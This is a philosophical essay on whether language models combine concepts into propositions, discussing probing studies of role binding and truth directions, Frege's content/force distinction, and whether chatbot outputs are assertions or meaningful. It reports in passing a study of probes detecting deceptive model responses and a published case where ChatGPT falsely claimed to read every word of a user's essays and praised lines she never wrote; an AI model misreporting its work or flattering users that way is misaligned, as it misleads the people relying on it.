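Researchers can also help a probe by how they set it up. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) used texts about beakers of coloured liquid. To test for a beaker's final contents, they gave the probe candidate descriptions and applied it to the network's activity at the eight tokens that had introduced that beaker. The probe therefore didn't have to identify which beaker the activity was about. But those tokens described the beaker's original contents, so any information there about its final contents had to come from the network.

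Even a linear probe could find a combination of concepts that the network never uses. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that a network may compute many combinations early on, before it is clear which ones later layers will need. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had found information about the state of the world in language models, but a test based on the models' predictions gave different results, so the models either lacked the information or weren't using it.

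Researchers can guard against some of these problems by training the same probe on random labels, which shows how well it can perform without relying on what the network has learned. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) proposes modelling how the network's training texts were produced, with the facts of interest as hidden causes. Sometimes several such models fit the texts equally well but differ on a hidden fact. If a probe gets that fact right, its success probably comes from its own training labels.

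The best answer to the sceptic is to change the network's activity and see how it behaves without the probe. In the Othello experiments, researchers altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The probe had helped the researchers decide what to change, but it took no part in choosing the moves, so whatever used the information about e4 was inside the network.

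Even a successful edit to a model may change less than a whole proposition. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

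### Who treated whom

The experiments on Alice and Sean involved pairs whose roles were obvious. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested pairs whose roles could be reversed, such as a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. They used four sentence constructions, including actives, passives and sentences like "It was the doctor who treated the nurse". Each person appeared equally often as the one acting and the one acted on, and equally often in first and second place, so position alone couldn't reveal the role. The full set had 2,400 sentences for each of three models.

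The researchers trained linear probes to decode a person's role from the network's activity at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the activity | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part as large as the J-space | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
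| The J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The network's activity differs when the roles are swapped, but almost all of the difference lies outside the J-space. Probes that could multiply numbers, as reading a tensor product may require, did no better on the J-space. In these models, at least, a J-space readout resembles a list of concepts because it leaves out structure that exists elsewhere in the network.

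The probes did not transfer well to new pairs. After training on two pairs of people and testing on a third, a probe with access to all the activity was right 28% of the time at the end of the sentence, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the set-up of the test. Accuracy at the person's own token was between 59% and 64%.

Poor transfer doesn't tell us whether the models reuse their roles. They may have no general role of agent, only separate representations such as DOCTOR AS AGENT, but Smolensky's method would also produce poor transfer. In the matrices above, the leopard's role is in the top row and the prey's is in the bottom row, so weights that read the top row can't be used to read the bottom one. To find the role of any animal, a probe would have to multiply the matrix by that animal's vector, which a linear probe can't do.

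Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. A push towards "doctor" could make the model more likely to say "doctor" about every sentence, so they checked whether it narrowed the gap between a sentence and its reversal. A push shifted the answers in the two Gemma models, but it didn't affect the gap more than pushes meant for someone not in the sentence in any of the three models. This is weak evidence, because a separate check on their editing method, swapping one person for another, failed in all three models.

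When the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at the person's token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, but it still identified 92% of the people by their profession. Removing random directions did little harm. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. The J-space may therefore help Gemma use roles, even though the probes couldn't read them there.

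This study did not test whether copying activity from "The nurse treated the doctor" into "The doctor treated the nurse" changes the answer, though Dawlah and colleagues suggest a similar test. The table shows which checks the main experiments include.

| Study | What the network has to bind | Guard against a misleading result | Did changing the activity change the output as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
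| Feng and Steinhardt | person and country | random vectors | yes |
| Dai and colleagues | person, relation and city | random labels and directions | yes |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | person and drink, among others | a different predicted answer for each mechanism | yes |
| Othello | colour and square | simpler probes in later work | yes |
| Dawlah and colleagues | agent and patient | random part of the activity, more powerful probes | no for pushes; removal harmed binding in one model of three |

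The causal evidence is strongest for pairings that don't require telling killer from victim. For reversible roles, the probes show that the network's activity contains information about who has which role, but they don't yet show that the network uses the part of the activity they read.

### Answers as evidence

A researcher can also ask the model who did what. With their activity unchanged, the three models named the right person 79%, 88% and 99% of the time. A model that relied on what doctors and nurses usually do would give the same answer to both versions and be right half the time. The models must therefore have used the concepts differently when the roles changed. This is good evidence that they combined the concepts, though the first model often failed.

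One reply is that the model doesn't need to represent the sentence's structure, because the text already contains it. The model can look back at the text as it answers, so it might find the noun before "treated" without having formed a claim about doctors and nurses. The passive sentences show that the model isn't using a rule this simple, but it could still be using a longer list of rules for different constructions.

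The model's looking back at the text helps explain when it combines the concepts, but is weak evidence that it doesn't combine them. A written name looks the same whether it belongs to a killer or a victim. To answer correctly, the model has to treat one name as the killer's, and it does so inside the network. It may do this only when asked a question, which would fit the failure to find a complete record of the boxes at the final token.

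A harder test would be to ask questions whose answers aren't stated in the text. Researchers could give a model the sentence "The leopard killed the impala" and ask which of the two animals might still hunt tomorrow. The sentence doesn't mention hunting, so the model can't copy the answer and has to use the difference between killing and being killed.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild gives the text a larger role, arguing in *Language and Thought* (2024) that language makes inference tractable because it leaves out most of the detail. "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each. He estimates that a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million bits, most of them for details such as the thief's clothes. A network that predicts video has to learn that the scene contains a thief, a bicycle and a theft, whereas a language model is trained on sentences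 in which people have already separated agents, actions and things.

Rothschild supports this by comparing AI systems. He holds that only those trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, while systems that play games or recognise faces are limited to those tasks. He says he would be wrong if, for example, a system learned from video alone to predict how people and objects would behave. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of language's format because, as he acknowledges, texts also contain an enormous amount of information about the world.

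If he is right, language models may owe much of their success to work people did in writing the texts. This would explain how a network could learn to combine concepts so well, but it wouldn't mean that the network relies on the text to combine them. When a child hears "The leopard killed the impala", the speaker has also combined the concepts already, but the child still has to understand which animal killed the other.

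Rothschild also thinks that language models count against Fodor, because they learned to reason with natural language without first having a language of thought. The models could still have developed something like one during training. The tags that Feng and Steinhardt found are not words in any text, and the same tags work for people in capital cities and for coloured shapes.

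## Representing a proposition without asserting it

A language model can keep track of who killed whom in a fable as well as in a news report. Getting the roles right doesn't commit it to anything, just as wondering whether leopards kill their prey didn't commit the girl to anything. Since Frege, most philosophers in his tradition have separated the content of a thought from what a thinker does with it. Their usual argument comes from conditionals.

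### The argument from conditionals

Suppose a ranger reasons as follows:

1. If leopards kill their prey, the herd will move.
2. Leopards kill their prey.
3. So the herd will move.

In line 1 the ranger does not assert that leopards kill their prey, and he could say that line even if he doubted it. He does assert it in line 2. Schmitz and Mras, in *Introduction*, quote Peter Geach's 1965 remark that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted, and yet be recognizably the same proposition".

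The ranger's argument is valid because the repeated words express the same proposition in both lines. Suppose they instead meant *r* in line 1 and *p* in line 2, and let *q* be the claim that the herd will move. The ranger would then be arguing from "if *r* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". Now suppose that *p* is true while *r* and *q* are false. On the simplest logical treatment, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so "if *r* then *q*" is true. Both premises would be true and the conclusion false.

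Asserting the words in line 2 therefore can't change what they contribute to the argument. Philosophers call this contribution the content, and they call what the speaker does with it, such as asserting it or asking about it, the force. Frege distinguished grasping a thought, judging it to be true and expressing that judgement in an assertion. In his logical notation, a vertical stroke at the front of a formula marks the judgement. With a modern arrow for "if ... then", line 1 becomes:

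⊢ (leopards kill their prey → the herd will move)

The stroke applies to the whole conditional, not to either clause. "Or" and "not" work the same way. For example, someone who says that leopards or hyenas killed the impala has not asserted that leopards did. "And" is less clear. A speaker who joins two claims with "and" seems to assert both, but followers of Frege still count this as one assertion of the whole.

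The first clause of the conditional can't be just a list of concepts, because LEOPARD, KILL and PREY alone don't determine which of the 24 claims the ranger is putting after "if". The concepts must therefore be combined, even though nobody is asserting the result. Putting a judgement stroke in front of the list wouldn't combine them.

### Hanks on cancelled predication

Peter Hanks, who explains the unity of a proposition by an act of predication, rejects Frege's separation. He argues that nothing can be true or false unless it involves taking a position on how things are, and that taking a position is a kind of commitment, like judging or asserting. If he is right, neutral content cannot be true or false, and someone who predicates killing of leopards has, in a basic way, judged that they kill.

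This makes the conditional a problem for him, because the ranger has combined the concepts in line 1 without committing himself. Hanks (2019), in *On cancellation*, discusses the same difficulty with "or". Someone who asserts that *a* is F or *b* is G predicates F of *a* without asserting that *a* is F. He holds that the context cancels the predication, so it doesn't count as an assertion. Cancellation is a feature of the context, which words such as "if" and "or" create, rather than something extra that the speaker does.

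In the Collège de France's *Varieties of cancellation*, Hanks adds that Frege needs cancellation too. Frege thought the declarative form of a sentence carries assertion. "Leopards kill their prey" keeps that form after "if", so something about the conditional must stop it being an assertion. But we can avoid this conclusion by denying, as François Recanati has, that declarative form carries assertion.

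Many critics object that if commitment joins *leopard* and *kill* into a proposition, the two should no longer form one when the context cancels the commitment. Hanks replies that cancellation removes nothing, and that a conditional contains more than a plain statement. This reply preserves the unity of the clause, but it makes his view hard to distinguish from Soames's, on which predication is neutral and judgement is added to it.

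Recanati tries to keep part of Hanks's idea by dividing force into two parts, a distinction he takes from R. M. Hare. "If leopards kill their prey, the herd will move" ends in the form of a statement, and "If leopards kill their prey, move the herd!" ends in the form of an order, yet the speaker of the first hasn't stated that the herd will move. Hare called the form the *tropic* and the speaker's commitment the *neustic*. According to Recanati, the context cancels only the neustic, and the tropic still holds the proposition together. He extends this to irony, where a speaker who mocks a rival with "Oh yes, leopards live on grass" indicates an assertion without making it.

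Hanks doubts that conditionals, fiction and irony have enough in common for one theory, but he thinks each is easy to explain separately. Indrek Reiland proposes a version in which predication commits the thinker and nothing is cancelled. *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation* (2023) objects that some acts represent the world without committing anyone to anything, and that Reiland would still need cancellation to explain them.

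Supposing seems to be such an act, which makes Hanks's starting point look doubtful. If the girl supposes that leopards live on grass, to see what would follow, she hasn't made a mistake. What she supposes is false, even though she takes no position on whether it is true. Hanks can say that she predicates in a context that cancels the commitment, but he then agrees that she has a thought that is true or false without having judged anything.

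Frege, Hanks and Recanati can therefore all accept that someone who is only supposing or imagining is thinking. They would disagree about a mind that supposed things but never judged. Frege's distinction allows for such a mind, but Hanks would have to explain how its thoughts could be cancelled judgements if it had never made an uncancelled one.

### One proposition as belief, goal or supposition

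Elizabeth Anscombe described two uses of a shopping list. A shopper uses "butter, bread" as instructions for what to put in his basket, and if the basket contains jam instead, he has made the mistake. If an observer writes the same words to record what the shopper bought, and the basket contains jam instead, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers say that the two lists have opposite directions of fit. The observer's list can be wrong only because everyone understands each item to mean that the shopper bought it. The words "butter, bread" are the same on both lists and don't mean this by themselves, so the observer's list is not a counterexample to the argument about lists.

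Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record a system's attitudes over time. A chess program's log might begin with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. The queen's move then appears as a goal and finally as an action. A log that recorded only "queen to f8" each time would not show whether the program was predicting the move, aiming at it or just considering it.

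A system's attitude to a proposition can matter a great deal. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes that members of some group are often denied loans with one that has this as its goal. He calls such states "generalized" propositional attitudes when he wants to leave open whether the system has a mind. Their contents can also be generalised to include what a map represents. He also distinguishes active attitudes from stored ones. In a neural network, an active judgement would be in the numbers the network computes as it runs, and a stored belief would be in the connection weights set by training. A model writing a recipe might therefore store the claim that leopards kill their prey while nothing about leopards is active.

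Concepts, propositions, attitudes and statements can come apart in computer systems, as four cases show.

| Case | Is there something true or false? | Does the system treat it as true? | Does it put it forward as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of word vectors | no | no | no |
| A network that encodes who killed whom in a fable | yes | at most within the fable | no |
| A network that relies on "leopards kill their prey" when it answers questions about real animals | yes | yes | not necessarily |
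| A chatbot that prints "Leopards kill their prey" | yes, on most views | not necessarily | disputed |

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes how Word2vec, a method published in 2013, trains a small network to predict missing words and then keeps one vector for each word. "Bank" therefore has the same vector in texts about rivers and texts about money. A sentence is just a row of these vectors, with nothing relating them to one another. Comparing vectors can show that "leopard" is used much like "lion", but the vectors contain no claim about either animal.

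The propositional probes that decoded people's jobs from a model's activity are evidence for the kind of encoding in the second row. They don't by themselves show that a model believes what it encodes, because the same method could decode the jobs of characters in a story.

A system doesn't have to go through the rows in order. A recorded announcement can state that leopards kill their prey even though nothing in the loudspeaker has combined any concepts. A model can also rely on a claim it never prints or, when a user asks for a convincing lie, print a claim it treats as false.

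### Directions that separate true from false

Researchers have looked for the difference between the second and third cases by training probes on statements they already know to be true or false. The probes Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained in 2023 averaged between 71% and 83% accuracy across several topics, depending on the model.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite readings, so that the two probabilities add up to one:

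P(leopards kill their prey) + P(leopards do not kill their prey) = 1

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods and found that the probes often failed on negated statements, even when they had done well on the plain ones. They also pointed out that a probe may detect a property that merely tends to accompany truth, such as wide acceptance. If people widely accept either a statement or its negation, but not both, wide acceptance satisfies the equation as well as truth does.

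In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation of the failures. They found that truth affects a model's activity along two directions, one of which reverses for negated statements. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements then picks up a mixture of the two:

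reading = g × t + h × t × s

Here g and h are the strengths of the two directions. The probe can't separate them in training, because *s* is always 1. Suppose g is 1, h is 2, and the probe classifies any positive reading as true.

| Statement | t | s | Reading | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards kill their prey | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | true |
| Leopards do not kill their prey | −1 | −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | true |
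| Leopards live on grass | −1 | 1 | −1 − 2 = −3 | false |
| Leopards do not live on grass | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | false |

With these invented strengths, the probe is always right about affirmative statements and always wrong about negated ones, because t × s has the same value for a claim and its denial. The product measures whether leopards, killing and prey belong together in the way the sentence mentions, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements could easily mistake this for a measure of truth. Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, separated the two directions and classified about 94% of statements correctly.

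Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether the directions affect what a model does. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) reports that they chose their statements to avoid some of the earlier problems and then changed the activity of two LLaMA models. Shifting it along the truth direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way did the reverse. The statement stayed the same while the model's treatment of it changed, much as the girl's attitude changed when she went from wondering to believing.

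More recent results are mixed. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that some models had no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models had clearer ones, especially where negation was involved. The same year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect when Llama-3.3-70B was being deceptive. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. This is useful evidence that a model's activity can differ between sincere and insincere statements, but weaker evidence about belief, because the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the topic of deception, rather than whether the model believes the claim.

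### Whether a truth direction is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for calling a representation in a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The probe in the invented example fails on coherence because it classifies both a claim and its denial as true. Bürger and colleagues' two directions do better, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide evidence of use. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that uniformity depends on the model. As Williams and Bayne emphasise, Herrmann and Levinstein think a representation can meet these standards to varying degrees.

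A direction could meet all four and still fall short of belief, because it may track only what the current text presents as true, rather than what the model treats as true about the world. Most of the statements in these experiments stand alone, with nothing to indicate that they belong to a story or a supposition, so they do little to separate the two. Researchers could test this by asking a model to suppose that leopards eat only grass and to work out what a leopard in that world would do at dusk, then asking whether leopards really eat only grass. If the truth direction marked the claim as true during the supposition, but the model still answered correctly afterwards, the direction would be tracking what the model was temporarily assuming. If the direction marked the claim as false throughout, it would be a better candidate for belief, and the model would have to represent the supposition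 somewhere else.

Marking a claim as false is also a commitment, since a thinker who rejects the claim that leopards live on grass accepts that they don't. Frege's distinction requires a third possibility, in which the network encodes the claim without marking it as true or false. Probes that sort every statement into true or false aren't designed to detect this third case.

Goals are harder to find with a probe because, as Chalmers points out, training one requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can look up whether leopards kill their prey, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. They might instead look for goals through the tasks a model carries out. Williams and Bayne report that Eric Todd and colleagues found "function vectors", compact patterns that make a model carry out a task such as translating a word or naming its opposite. Across many different texts, adding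 such a vector starts the task and disrupting it interrupts the task. The vectors therefore guide action somewhat as an intention does, although an instruction to find opposites is much simpler than the goal that a particular proposition be true.

### Whether chatbots assert

When a chatbot prints "Leopards kill their prey", it seems to be telling the user something. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take this appearance seriously. First, developers train chatbots to be informative, so one function of their outputs is arguably to give true information. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and we object to a false statement in an answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots can defend a claim when challenged, give reasons for it and take it back. Whether this amounts to assertion depends on what assertion is.

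On Paul Grice's account, asserting depends on the speaker's intentions. When the guide told the girl that leopards kill their prey, he intended her to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because she recognised it. Most philosophers who accept this account deny that chatbots assert, because they doubt that chatbots have any intentions, let alone intentions about what someone will recognise. Language models seemed able to reason about people's mental states in early tests, but the ability proved brittle in more detailed ones. Williams and Bayne reply that Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for adults, who often talk without working out what their listeners think.

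Commitment accounts focus instead on what a speaker becomes responsible for. Someone who asserts that leopards kill their prey takes on a duty to defend or withdraw that assertion. On this account, chatbots can make assertions if it is enough to behave as though they had such duties. It probably isn't enough, because a duty exists only if someone owes it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that what a listener is owed is always owed by the speaker in particular, so it is hard to fill the gap in responsibility by pointing to the company that runs the chatbot.

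Several philosophers have tried to treat chatbots as proxies that speak on someone else's behalf. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and although she does the talking, he is responsible for the request. The proxy account works when an organisation takes responsibility for everything a system produces, as a police department does when its system issues traffic fines. But nobody at a company has read or endorsed what its chatbot tells a particular user about leopards. Williams and Bayne also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn (2025). A proxy who reads from a script isn't making the assertion, while one who is free to choose the words is making assertions about what the person they represent believes, and so needs all the abilities that assertion requires.

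On norm accounts, asserting is like playing chess, in that nobody can do it unless certain rules apply to them. One proposed rule is to assert only what one knows. Butlin and Viebahn think such rules apply only to speakers whom others can sanction for breaking them. A speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition and that some may meet the second, since human ratings shape a model during training. They deny that current chatbots meet the third, because nothing is good or bad for a system that isn't conscious and doesn't care about anything.

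The argument for the third condition uses the example of a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It therefore responds to its users' assessment of its reliability, but it is hard to believe that it asserts the room is at 20 degrees.

Williams and Bayne draw the milder conclusion that chatbots make what they call proto-assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may understand little about other minds or the rules of conversation. They think chatbots do this too, with a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Their critics can answer that assertion, like betting, is something one either does or doesn't do. That seems too strict for children, who presumably become able to assert gradually.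 But the thermometer is a problem for the idea that assertion comes in degrees, because it meets two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions. And someone who thinks that having something to lose is essential to assertion won't accept that meeting the other two conditions is enough for a chatbot.

None of these accounts requires a thinker to assert anything. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot that represents leopards as killing their prey has a content that can be asserted, and lacks only the standing to assert it.

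### Whether the printed sentence means anything

Some philosophers think that there is nothing for a chatbot to assert, because the words it prints have no meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that they are literally meaningless and that users make believe otherwise, as children do when they treat a box as a fire engine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the same conclusion about literal meaning from two premises:

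1. A sentence that someone produces has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect most people to judge that she has said something false, and they conclude that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "The leopard killed the impala while it was drinking", either animal may have been drinking, and the words alone don't determine which.

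They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Sounds and marks could have meant anything, and a speaker's intention is needed to determine which language's conventions apply. In Britain, "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canada it means something to wear. Conventions limit what a speaker can intend, so nobody can make "leopard" mean "teapot" at will. But on their view, conventions are not enough without intentions.

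Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more hopeful about the connection between models and the world. They start from an old worry that a machine trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could look up one string of symbols after another without ever connecting any of them to a thing. Language models that learn from text alone seem to be in a similar position. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several senses of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is reference, the relation between a representation and what it is about. They hold that some models have the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires, particularly models that developers have adjusted using people's ratings of their answers. On their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

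This directly challenges the idea that training on text prevents a model's states from referring to leopards, but it doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. A model's state could refer to leopards without the model intending it to, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to claim that models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

Other defenders of meaningful outputs reject the first premise. Grindrod thinks a model's words can mean something even if the model has no meaningful mental states, because words get much of their meaning from a language that already exists. Stone and Stojnić (2026) similarly call meaning "a low bar" in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They point out that even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind. If the guide means to say that the leopard killed the impala but accidentally says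 "The impala killed the leopard", it seems natural to call his sentence false, whatever he intended.

Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. Its replies included a claim to be reading "every word" and praise for lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if we give the words their ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that readers supply the meaning, and that the reader's interpretation is what is false. Baggio and Murphy take a similar position in *On the referential capacity of language models*, where they argue that a model's output is true or false only in relation to its readers' language ability. They also doubt that "here" in a chatbot's answer refers to any place, since the model isn't anywhere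 in the relevant sense.

Ambiguity is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best evidence, but it shows only that something must select one meaning when the language allows several. An intention usually does this in a person, but in a model the surrounding text may do it, or the network's activity may favour one reading and lead the model to answer later questions about who was drinking in line with that reading. When a sentence has only one reading in the language that the user and the chatbot are plainly using, there is little left for an intention to select.

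However, if the printed words get their meaning from the public language, that meaning is poor evidence about the network. A parrot's owner could teach it to say "Leopards kill their prey", and an English speaker would hear a true sentence even if the parrot had never combined the concepts LEOPARD, KILL and PREY.
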